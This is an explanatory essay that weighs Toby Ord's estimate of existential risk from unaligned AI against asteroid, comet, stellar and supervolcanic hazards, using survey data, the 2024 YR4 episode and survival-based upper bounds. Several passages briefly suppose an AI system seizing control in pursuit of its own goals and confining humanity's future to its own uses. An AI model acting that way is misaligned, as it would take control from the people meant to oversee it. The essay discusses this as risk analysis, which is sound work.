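# How to weigh AI risk against very unlikely cosmic hazards

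## What is being compared, and why is it difficult?

Several kinds of event could end human history or permanently ruin its prospects. Natural hazards, which do not come from human action, include supervolcanoes and cosmic hazards. Cosmic hazards come from space or from fundamental physics, and include asteroids, comets and exploding stars. Anthropogenic risks come from human action or technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists have studied some of these dangers for decades and others hardly at all, so any ranking compares well-supported estimates with much less certain ones.

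The best-known attempt is a table in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord. It gives his best estimate of the chance that each danger would permanently destroy humanity's prospects within the next hundred years. The figures here come from Aird (2020), who copied them into a public database of such estimates. The last column is simple division.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | How many times larger the AI figure is |
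|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| All natural hazards together | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | – |

"Unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. Ord puts the risk from all dangers combined at 1 in 6, and AI accounts for more than half of it.

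Supervolcanoes account for practically the whole natural total. Anyone who compares AI with nature as a whole is therefore mostly comparing it with volcanoes, and gets a ratio of a thousand. Compare AI with asteroids and comets alone and the ratio is a hundred thousand. (Ord lists naturally arising pandemics separately, also at 1 in 10,000, because air travel and modern medicine have changed that danger so much that its history is a poor guide.)

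### How Ord arrived at the figures

Risk estimates for natural hazards start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a given period. Calculating a base rate requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to count. Astronomers can also track large asteroids near the Earth and calculate their paths.

The chance that a hazard occurs can be much higher than the chance that it ends humanity, though, as supervolcanoes show. An eruption counts as supervolcanic if it produces more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock. The chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 200, yet Ord's figure in the table is 1 in 10,000, which implies that only about one such eruption in fifty would do permanent damage. Geologists have not measured that fraction. Ord's main reason for thinking it is low is that *Homo sapiens* has survived some 2,000 centuries,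 which would have included about ten such eruptions at a rate of one every 200 centuries.

Ord is open about all this. In a 2020 podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *#72*), he separated the "scientific numbers" in his chapters, such as the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth, from the table, where he had tried to "cordon off my own subjective estimates". He pointed out that even for asteroids, nobody knows how well people would cope after an impact, or whether stockpiled food would be enough for them to survive.

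Every row of the table is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Some of these credences are based more on counting than others.

The AI row has none. Ord reached 1 in 10 by multiplying two estimates: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. For the 50% he relied on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys in which both AI experts and the public gave answers of around 50%. For the 20% he pointed to the researchers who work on aligning AI with human values, who find the problem extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Both estimates rely on an analogy. Humans, rather than orangutans or blackbirds, control what happens on Earth because of their unusual mental abilities, and a more capable system might take over that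 position. This is a reasonable way to think about something new, but there are no past cases from which to calculate how often a species stays in charge after building something more intelligent than itself.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, noticed that Ord's numbers in the table were higher for more unprecedented dangers. Ord agreed that the connection was strong. Precedents provide data, and for dangers that humanity has survived many times, the data confirm that the rate is low. A critic could conclude that the AI figure partly reflects ignorance. Ord answered that a sceptic who starts near zero and demands proof may be doing something useful for science as an institution, but is not describing a sensible credence. He questioned why anyone should start out nearly certain that humans will stay in control. Koehler replied that on this reasoning people should worry most about whatever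 they understand least, including things nobody has thought of yet. Ord accepted that there must be some positive case for concern and said that the analogy with human intelligence supplied one. The estimate then depends heavily on how much weight that analogy deserves, and reasonable people disagree about this far more than astronomers disagree about orbits.

### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

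Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Its three forms are extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Existential risk is the probability of any of these, so it is at least as large as extinction risk, the probability that no humans remain. A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide, but humanity may recover from it. By Ord's estimates, even the worst volcanic eruptions would nearly always be global catastrophes rather than existential ones.

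The distinction matters a great deal for AI. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," Ord told Wiblin and colleagues. He thought a system that went badly wrong might well keep humans around, because they might be the most interesting thing within its reach, but limit their future to whatever use it had for them. His table therefore does not show that AI is 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid to kill everyone, although it is easy to read it that way.

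Differences in time span also make estimates hard to compare. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Ord's figure is similar, but Hubinger's claim is much stronger because it covers a narrower outcome in a tenth of the time. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but he gives no time span, so his estimate is hard to compare with any other.

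Ord's figures also allow for what people will do about the dangers. If humanity continued to mostly ignore them, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. People's response could greatly change the risk from AI, but not the risk from an exploding star, which nobody can stop. Two people who agree on every technical question about AI may therefore still give different numbers because one has more faith in governments.

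### From annual to century figures

Some authors give risks per year and others per century. Suppose a hazard has the same probability *p* every year, and one year's outcome has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through a single year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a hundred is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. The risk over the century is whatever remains:

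century risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^100

One of the estimates in Aird's database is 0.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a year is 0.998 and the chance of surviving a century is 0.998 to the hundredth power, or about 0.819, so the century risk is about 18.1%. Multiplying 0.2% by a hundred would give 20%, which is too high because it counts catastrophes in years that humanity would never have reached. For very small risks the difference is negligible, so 1 in a million per century is effectively 1 in 100 million per year.

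The formula fits asteroids in an average century fairly well, but it fits AI badly. Ord's 10% works out at about 0.1% a year, though he did not believe the danger was the same every year. In 2020 he did not really think an AI catastrophe could happen the following year; he expected the risk to come with a particular transition, whenever that arrived. An annual AI figure derived from a century figure is only an average, not an estimate of the risk for next year.

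### Is even the order of magnitude right?

Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude (the right number of zeros), and said each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Michael Aird, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, thought this warning too weak. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), he first responded half in jest ("Only a factor of 3?!") and wondered whether the figures might be 10 to 50 times too high or too low. The serious objection is that even someone who has spent a decade on a subject like this may not know the right order of magnitude. Aird thought this applied less to hazards such as asteroids, for which there is relevant evidence and fairly well-established, though imperfect, models.

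Suppose every figure is wrong by a factor of 50, in whichever direction narrows the gap. The risk from AI falls to 0.2%. The risk from asteroids and comets rises to 0.005%, so the AI risk is still 40 times as large. But the risk from all natural hazards together rises to 0.5%, which is higher than the risk from AI. The ranking of AI above asteroids would therefore survive much larger errors than the ranking of AI above all natural hazards combined. However, a natural risk of 0.5% a century is very hard to square with humanity's long survival, from which Ord infers a natural risk below about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%.

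An estimate of 1 in 10 could also be a hundred times too high, but it can be at most ten times too low, since no probability exceeds 1. One critic, James Fodor, put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the coming century at 0.05%, according to Aird's database. This is 1/200 of Ord's figure, but still five times Ord's figure for all natural hazards combined. Fodor added that nobody should take his number very seriously, a reasonable caution that applies to the high estimates too.

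Aird also pointed out that it is unclear what the AI row covers. What counts as an asteroid is clear, but AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control in pursuit of its own goals. A system could also make a terrible mistake while trying to obey, or faithfully serve a malicious owner. It might give people what they believe they value rather than what they would value on reflection. Or AI might have no goals at all and still upset the balance between nuclear powers. If Ord's 10% covers only some of these possibilities, his estimate of the total risk from AI must be higher than the table suggests.

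Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that 2% is not very different from 10% in an area that depends so heavily on judgement, and that people should act in much the same way in either case. He also said that new evidence could change the big, uncertain numbers the most.

Ord's estimates had changed little four years later. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he reviewed the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He judged that the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, while the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and none had "moved that far". He thought the shift in AI from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects on the risk. The leading systems of the time were not inherently agents and had absorbed a great deal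 of human writing about right and wrong, but he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them. He also thought the race between the largest technology companies had made the situation worse, while new interest from governments had helped.

The same talk distinguishes between changing a risk, as people do when they cut carbon emissions, and discovering that it was lower or higher all along. Most of the good news about asteroids is of the second kind. Astronomers plotted the orbits of the big ones and found that none was due to hit the Earth in the next century. With AI, it is much harder to tell whether a lower estimate would mean that the world had become safer or that forecasters had become better informed.

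### Size, trust and the next unit of effort

People usually turn probabilities into priorities by calculating expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives the example that if mathematicians could cut the probability that AI causes extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, counting only people now alive. Eliminating the entire asteroid and comet risk in Ord's table for a century would save about 8,000 expected lives, even if every such catastrophe would kill everyone.

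This comparison is less decisive than it looks because it combines questions that need separate answers. The first is how large each risk is, which Ord's table, the physical measurements and the surveys of experts all address. The second is how much to trust each number. A figure of 1 in a million from orbital data may deserve quite a different degree of confidence from a figure of 1 in 10 based on an analogy. The smaller figure may not always be the more reliable one, since the chance that a calculation contains a mistake can be far higher than the chance of the event it describes.

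Another question is where the next unit of money or work would do the most good. Aird noted that Ord's estimates are mainly about the scale of the risks, not how tractable they are or how many people already work on them. Gowers's figure of eight million lives assumes that somebody knows how to lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points. For asteroids, people knew they needed to survey the sky, and they have done most of that work.

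## How likely are the individual cosmic hazards?

To estimate the chance that an asteroid ends humanity this century, researchers in effect multiply four numbers:

extinction risk = (impacts per century above a chosen size) × (share of those asteroids still undiscovered) × (chance that such an impact causes a global catastrophe) × (chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction)

The first number comes from measurement. The second is also fairly reliable, although it depends on a model of how many asteroids there are. The third comes from simulations that scientists have almost nothing to test against, and the fourth is a guess. The formula also assumes that no catalogued asteroid will hit, which is a safe assumption for the large ones over the next century.

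### Counting asteroids and craters

Small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones, and the numbers fall in a fairly regular way as size goes up. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, uses a standard formula for the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than *D* kilometres:

N(>*D*) = 1148 × *D*^−2.354

A near-Earth asteroid is one whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The formula gives five such asteroids at least 10 km wide. Astronomers know of four, the largest 35 km across, so the fit is good. Such a formula is useful because it turns plentiful data on small asteroids into estimates for sizes with few or no examples, but it is much less trustworthy for sizes far outside the data.

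Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimated the number of near-Earth asteroids more carefully. They started from over 15,000 that the Catalina Sky Survey, a telescope programme in Arizona, detected between 2013 and 2022. Any survey misses objects that are too faint or in the wrong part of the sky. To correct for the misses, the team simulated asteroids on many kinds of orbit, calculated what fraction the survey would have detected, and scaled up the real counts. For example, if a survey detects one in four asteroids of some kind and has found 50, there are probably about 200.

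The team then had to convert brightness into size. A small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so they used an infrared space telescope's measurements of how much light asteroids reflect. Only 428 asteroids had suitable measurements, and the conversion was the largest source of error they could identify. They estimated that there are 830 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, give or take 60, and 20,000 wider than 140 metres, give or take 2,000.

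The team used simulated orbits to estimate the chance that any one asteroid hits the Earth. For an asteroid 1 km wide, the chance is around 1 in 530 million per year. With 830 such asteroids, one should hit the Earth about every 640,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 6,400 in an average century. Asteroids wider than 140 metres hit every 20,000 years on average, and those wider than 5 km about every 33 million years.

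Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimated the impact rate separately in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*. They simulated five million asteroids for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to the real population, that is one impact by an asteroid wider than 140 metres every 11,000 years, nearly twice the rate Nesvorný and colleagues found. The disagreement is not alarming, because with only three hits, one more or one fewer would change the estimate by a third.

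Nugent and colleagues also collected estimates going back to 1941. These estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 per year, but the three newest agree to within a factor of about two. Because the early figures were roughly right despite all the discoveries since, Nugent and colleagues infer that undiscovered asteroids move on much the same orbits as the known ones. They exclude objects from outside the solar system, of which they knew only two.

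Researchers can check impact estimates based on asteroid numbers against crater counts. They mostly use craters on the Moon, because erosion and oceans have destroyed or hidden much of the Earth's record. Nesvorný and colleagues converted their asteroid numbers into predicted lunar craters (a 1 km asteroid makes one about 20 km wide), and their result fell between the two standard crater counts. The check is imperfect because most large craters are on very old ground and may record a different population of impactors. Salotti points out that the Moon's giant basins all formed more than three billion years ago, when impacts were far more common.

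Nesvorný and colleagues predict that a 10-metre asteroid hits Earth about every 40 years, while observed fireballs suggest one every 10 years. They suspect that their assumptions about how much light small asteroids reflect are wrong. This does not much affect the estimates for large asteroids, but it shows that even estimates based on measurements can be off by a factor of four.

### How many are still undiscovered?

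Surveys have lowered the estimated chance of an asteroid impact in the next century, though they don't change the long-run rate. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that surveys have established the paths of 95% of the asteroids wider than 1 km, and cites Ord's estimate that the chance of an impact by one that size in the coming century is now 1 in 120,000. With one impact every 640,000 years and 5% of the asteroids left to find, the chance works out to 1 in 128,000, close to Ord's estimate.

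The 95% figure is uncertain. When the catalogue of near-Earth asteroids passed 40,000 in late 2025, it contained 877 wider than 1 km, according to heise online's *Planetary Defense*. That is more than the 830 that Nesvorný and colleagues estimate exist, though within their margin of error. Two earlier models put the total at 981 and about 1,000, which would mean astronomers had found a little under 90%. So there might be hardly any left to find, or over a hundred. With 120 left, the risk for the next century would be closer to 1 in 45,000. That changes the risk by a factor of three, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in later steps of the chain.

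The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. Nugent and colleagues quote three estimates, ranging from 38% to 55%, of the share of asteroids wider than 140 metres that astronomers had found by about 2023. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* gives a share of only about 30% for those between 100 and 300 metres wide.

By 16 November 2026, astronomers had catalogued 43,112 near-Earth asteroids and could not completely rule out an impact for 2,215 of them (ESA, 2026). The main survey at the Rubin Observatory in Chile started in July 2026, and ESA's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) predicted rapid growth in discoveries, but up to mid-November the count was still rising at about the pace of 2025. NEO Surveyor, a dedicated space telescope, will look for asteroids by their heat, which makes dark ones easier to find. NASA was still building it in late October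 (NASA, 2026). These instruments will mostly find asteroids that could devastate a region, so they matter less for extinction risk, though they should show how many large asteroids remain undiscovered.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

Once astronomers spot an asteroid, they estimate its probability of hitting Earth, and that estimate can change in a way that looks alarming. Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered on 27 December 2024, had a possible impact date of 22 December 2032. It is about 60 metres wide, so it could have wrecked a city but not a civilisation.

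The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose from 1.2% on 27 January 2025 to 3.1% on 18 February, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025). NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* (2025) describes this as the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.004% by 23 February, and the network declared that there was no significant potential for an impact within a century.

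The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can rise as astronomers collect more observations, then drop suddenly. Early observations do not fix an orbit precisely, so astronomers can only say that the asteroid will be somewhere along a strip of space. If the strip is 80 Earth-widths long and includes the Earth, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it, the chance of a hit is 1 in 80, or about 1.2%. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%, although the asteroid has not changed course. As further observations shorten the strip, the Earth usually falls outside it and the chance drops to nearly zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and sudden drop as a well-understood pattern.

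The later fall to zero doesn't show that the 3.1% estimate was wrong. About three in every hundred asteroids that reach 3.1% should hit, so the odds were about 31 to 1 that the figure would end at zero.

The estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon followed the same pattern. NASA put it at 0.8% in February 2025, and it later rose to 4.3%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). The asteroid then became too faint for ground-based telescopes, but astronomers observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. Observation alone was therefore enough to rule out an impact with either the Earth or the Moon in 2032.

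In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit an asteroid's moon about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second. Nugent and colleagues think a similar mission could plausibly deflect an object of about that size, given years or decades of notice. Asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation are much harder to move.

### From impact to catastrophe, and from catastrophe to extinction

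From here on, the estimates rest on much less. A big enough impact would throw up dust, start fires across continents and release sulphur, all of which could cool the planet. In the worst case the dust would stop photosynthesis. Nugent and colleagues explain that researchers have had to make do with evidence from ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests, because nobody has observed a large impact on the Earth. (They add that this is a rare case in which scientists do not want more data.)

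Experts usually describe the impact hazard in terms of a threshold size, above which an object hitting Earth would cause a global catastrophe. *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Mani, Erwin and Johnson, 2023) reproduces a table adapted from NASA in which 1 km is a "possible" global catastrophe, 5 km is above the threshold and 10 km causes a mass extinction. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave 3 km as the best estimate of the threshold at the time. The choice of threshold matters a great deal because objects wider than 1 km hit Earth about fifty times as often as those wider than 5 km.

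In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) surveyed the literature and found that it covers physics and the environment in much more depth than how people would cope. Ord admitted the same gap in his own asteroid figure. Baum concludes that the global catastrophe threshold is deeply uncertain and "may not even exist", because some small impacts might cause a catastrophe while some larger ones might not, depending on where they landed and how fragile the world was.

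Baum's most striking example is an accidental nuclear war, since an asteroid exploding in the air could look like a nuclear attack. He notes that false alarms of other kinds have happened many times. He therefore proposes two cautious size limits for policy, 100 metres for global environmental effects and 1 metre for an accidental nuclear war. He argues that with so little data, policymakers should not assume that anything larger would do only local damage, though he does not predict that a 100-metre asteroid would end civilisation.

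The formal models have the same difficulty. In conference slides, Mathias (2019) examined the standard model for the global effects of impacts, which range from disrupted regional weather to human extinction, and described it as "Completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics." The slides also list global effects as the largest hazard in these assessments, so the largest part of the estimated risk has the least scientific support.

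Estimates of the last step, from catastrophe to extinction, are more openly guesswork. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* quotes the researcher Luisa Rodriguez on a disaster, such as an asteroid impact, that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and severely disrupts the climate. Rodriguez thinks such a disaster is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, with a probability between 1% and 10%. After all, 800 million people would still be alive. Both ends of that range seem plausible to me, and presumably to most readers, which is a problem because they differ by a factor of ten.

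### Why Ord and Salotti differ by so much

Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, compares Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for the next century with a figure of about 1 in 300 million from Salotti. However, Ord and Salotti estimate different things, and 1 in 300 million is not really Salotti's figure for the next century.

Salotti counts only impacts by objects about 100 km wide, because they would release enough energy to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. He thinks there would still be safe places to survive after a 10 km impact, like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. Ord thinks a 10 km impact would threaten human extinction. Mani and colleagues estimate one 10 km impact per 100 million years, while Salotti's extrapolation gives one 100 km impact per 30 billion years. The choice of size alone therefore changes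 the estimated frequency by a factor of 300.

One impact per 30 billion years is 1 in 300 million per century, which matches the number Stern quotes. But this is a long-run average, and no near-Earth asteroid is currently close to 100 km wide. Salotti's own figures for the next century are far lower, at less than 1 in 140 billion for giant asteroids and about 1 in 450 billion for giant comets. He treats the extinction risk from the asteroids as negligible, on the strong assumption that people would have centuries of warning and could settle Mars. He suggests that as few as 110 settlers might be enough, and reports that the paper's reviewers found this hard to believe.

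| What the figure measures | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km, average century | 1 in 6,400 |
| Asteroid over 1 km, next century, after surveys | 1 in 120,000 |
| Asteroid over 10 km, average century | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Object over 100 km, average century | 1 in 300,000,000 |
| Comet over 100 km, next century | 1 in 450,000,000,000 |

The third row matches Ord's figure only by coincidence. His estimate includes comets as well as asteroids, accounts for the surveys, and covers existential risk rather than extinction alone. His estimate and his 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact by an object wider than 1 km together imply that at most about one such impact in eight would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. No measurement supports or refutes that fraction.

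Salotti's cut-off leaves out smaller and much more common impacts that people would probably survive. If a 10 km impact had only a 1% chance of causing extinction, impacts of that size would add a risk of 1 in 100 million in an average century, three times as much as all the 100 km impacts together. His figure is better read as the risk of an impact that almost nobody could survive than as the whole risk of extinction from impacts.

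### Comets and passing stars

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, and most spend nearly all that time too far away to see, so astronomers cannot list them in advance as they do asteroids. Salotti estimates that astronomers would have less than about six years' warning of even a giant one. To get his 1 in 450 billion, he estimated that about 1.5 giant comets have orbits that cross the Earth's, and gave each an orbit of 165,000 years and a 2.4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth each time it comes round. The number of giants is the weak point, because he extrapolated it from comets a hundredth as wide. Across that range of widths, changing the exponent in the size formula by one changes the answer a hundredfold. Using his inputs, about one comet wider than 1 km comes inside the Earth's orbit each year, so the chance of a hit by one of these is very roughly 1 in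 4 million per century. That is well below the figure for undiscovered asteroids, but surveys can do much less to reduce it.

Passing stars are a hazard mainly because one that comes close enough disturbs the distant cloud of icy bodies around the Sun and sends some of them inwards as comets. Salotti cites work suggesting that the number of new comets could rise about tenfold for a few million years afterwards. A very close pass could also disturb the planets' orbits, but not in the next century. The nearest star is more than four light-years away and, at typical stellar speeds, would take tens of thousands of years to get here.

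### Exploding stars

A supernova is an exploding star, and a gamma-ray burst is a short, narrow beam of intense radiation from some collapsing or colliding stars. Either could damage the ozone layer badly enough to let dangerous ultraviolet light reach the ground. Astronomers calculate the risk by multiplying the estimated rate of these events in the galaxy by the share that would occur within a lethal distance. That distance is usually put at a few tens of light-years for a supernova and several thousand for a gamma-ray burst, but the burst's beam also has to point at the Earth.

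ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a rate of one dangerous event near Earth every 250 to 500 million years, or between 1 in 2.5 million and 1 in 5 million per century. Ord's figure for stellar explosions is several hundred times lower, partly because an event that destroys much of the ozone layer would not necessarily cause extinction. The lethal distance is also uncertain, and small changes in it matter because the volume of space grows with the cube of the distance. If a supernova is dangerous at twice the assumed distance, about eight times as many will be dangerous.

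### Supervolcanoes

Risk estimates for supervolcanoes are usually higher than for any cosmic hazard. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that eruptions on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. Even once every 6 million years is a chance of 1 in 60,000 per century, twice that of an impact by an undiscovered asteroid wider than 1 km. The range is wide partly because the geological record is poor. Mani and colleagues report that over 80% of the eruptions large enough to affect the climate may be missing from it. They put the chance of a smaller, magnitude 7 eruption this century at one in six. The last one, Tambora in 1815, made the following European summer 1–2°C colder than normal. The main danger is that cooling will cause harvests to fail. Cooling depends more on sulphur than on the volume of rock, so the biggest eruption is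 not always the worst. Newer evidence makes it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, as researchers once thought, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction.

### The estimates side by side

The estimates below are for how likely each event is, not how likely it is to cause extinction. They exclude vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of space, because there are no past cases to count.

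| Hazard | Method | Estimate | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids over 1 km | Sky surveys, corrected for missed objects | About 1 in 120,000 next century | Whether an impact leads to catastrophe and extinction |
| Long-period comets over 1 km | Observed arrivals × chance of a hit per passage | About 1 in 4 million per century | Sizes and numbers of unseen comets |
| Passing stars | Distances and speeds of nearby stars | No close pass next century | Later effect on comets |
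| Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts | Galactic rate × share within lethal distance | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million per century | Lethal distance and effects on people |
| Toba-size eruptions | Geological record | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 per century | Missing eruptions and effects on food |

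## What does humanity's survival so far tell us about natural risk?

Adding up natural hazards one by one leaves out any that nobody has discovered, and the last steps of each estimate are mostly guesswork. Ord's argument from humanity's long survival avoids both problems, because *Homo sapiens* has lived with every natural hazard, known and unknown, for at least 200,000 years.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates an upper limit on humanity's natural extinction risk. The true risk may be far lower.

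### From 200,000 years to an upper limit

The calculation assumes that the risk of extinction stays the same from year to year. Call the yearly rate μ. The chance that a species lasts at least *t* years is then

exp(−μ*t*)

which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −μ*t*. For rates this low, it gives practically the same answer as multiplying the yearly survival chances together. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, a species has a 13.5% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 10,000, its chance is about 1 in 500 million.

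Humanity did last that long, so a rate that made survival very unlikely is a poor explanation of what happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million per year, at which survival would have been almost certain. The ratio of the two survival chances is the relative likelihood. To find the rate at which humanity's survival would have been only a tenth as probable, set the ratio at 0.1:

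exp(−μ × 200,000) = 0.1

μ × 200,000 = 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10)

μ = 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 per year

Over a century, that is about 1 in 870. A more cautious reader can use a relative likelihood of one in a million, which raises the logarithm from 2.3 to 13.8 and the limit to about 1 in 14,000 per year, or 1 in 140 per century.

The choice of starting date matters too, because a longer record gives a lower limit.

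| Start of the record | Years | Limit per year (relative likelihood 0.1) | Same limit per century | Stricter test (one in a million), per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 430 |
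| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural hazards is below every limit in the table. The last row deserves some caution, though, because it is based on the survival of the whole *Homo* lineage. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, and a lineage is more likely to survive than any single species within it.

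A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that the evidence shifts the odds against the higher rate by a factor of ten, not that the rate has a 10% chance of being that high. Someone who thought 1 in 87,000 and the very low rate equally plausible beforehand should now favour the low one by ten to one, while someone who thought the higher rate ten times as plausible should now be undecided. Under the stricter test, which gives the 1 in 14,000 limit, only someone who had favoured the higher rate by a million to one would still be undecided. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the 1 in 14,000 limit as nearly certain and the 1 in 87,000 limit as likely.

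### What the limit covers

The calculation uses only the fact that humanity has survived, so it doesn't require a list of hazards. If some unknown natural process wiped out a species like ours every 50,000 years on average, humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving this long.

This limit assumes that the danger has stayed the same or fallen. If the rate has varied, the limit applies to its average over the whole period, and a hazard that has recently become much worse could exceed it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of natural disease. If it now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions, such as air travel, must have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, or at least 870 times if the limit is based on the two-million-year record.

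The limit on natural risk does not apply to AI, because no earlier generation faced AI. A short record also rules out very little risk. For a ten-year-old technology, the same method excludes only risks above about 21% per year, at a relative likelihood of 0.1.

A short record can make a technology look dangerous without showing that it is. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) uses a standard formula for the annual probability of something that has never happened, 1 divided by three times the number of years without it. This gives about 1 in 600,000 for natural extinction, based on 200,000 years, and about 1 in 230 for catastrophe from nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years. The second figure is some 2,600 times the first only because the record is that much shorter.

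Arguing that human-caused risks are larger therefore requires separate evidence about them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer some for nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural risk. The comparison depends on Kennedy's estimate and an assumed fraction, and the researchers admit that it is much more speculative than the limit itself.

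They checked the limit against other records. Their highest estimate of a typical mammal species' extinction risk is 1 in 560,000 per year. The median species on the human branch of the family tree lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossils. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, including the lesser ones, or about one every 30 million years. All of these figures imply rates below 1 in 87,000 per year. Super-eruptions are more frequent, but humanity has already survived several.

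### The survivorship objection

Any species that studies its own past will find that it survived, whether the danger was large or small. Some researchers therefore conclude that humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence of low natural risk than it seems.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, gave the extreme example of a universe where something sterilizes a typical region every 10,000 years and the Earth has been extraordinarily lucky. They thought our survival did not seem to rule this out, since only people in a lucky region would be alive to consider the question.

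Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to disasters that people might survive. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence. To see how it might distort an estimate, suppose a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption with survivors, and 45 end in extinction. Only 5 of the 55 histories with survivors include an eruption, so survivors would see eruptions at a rate of 1 in 11 when the true rate is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

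The factor grows as the event gets deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

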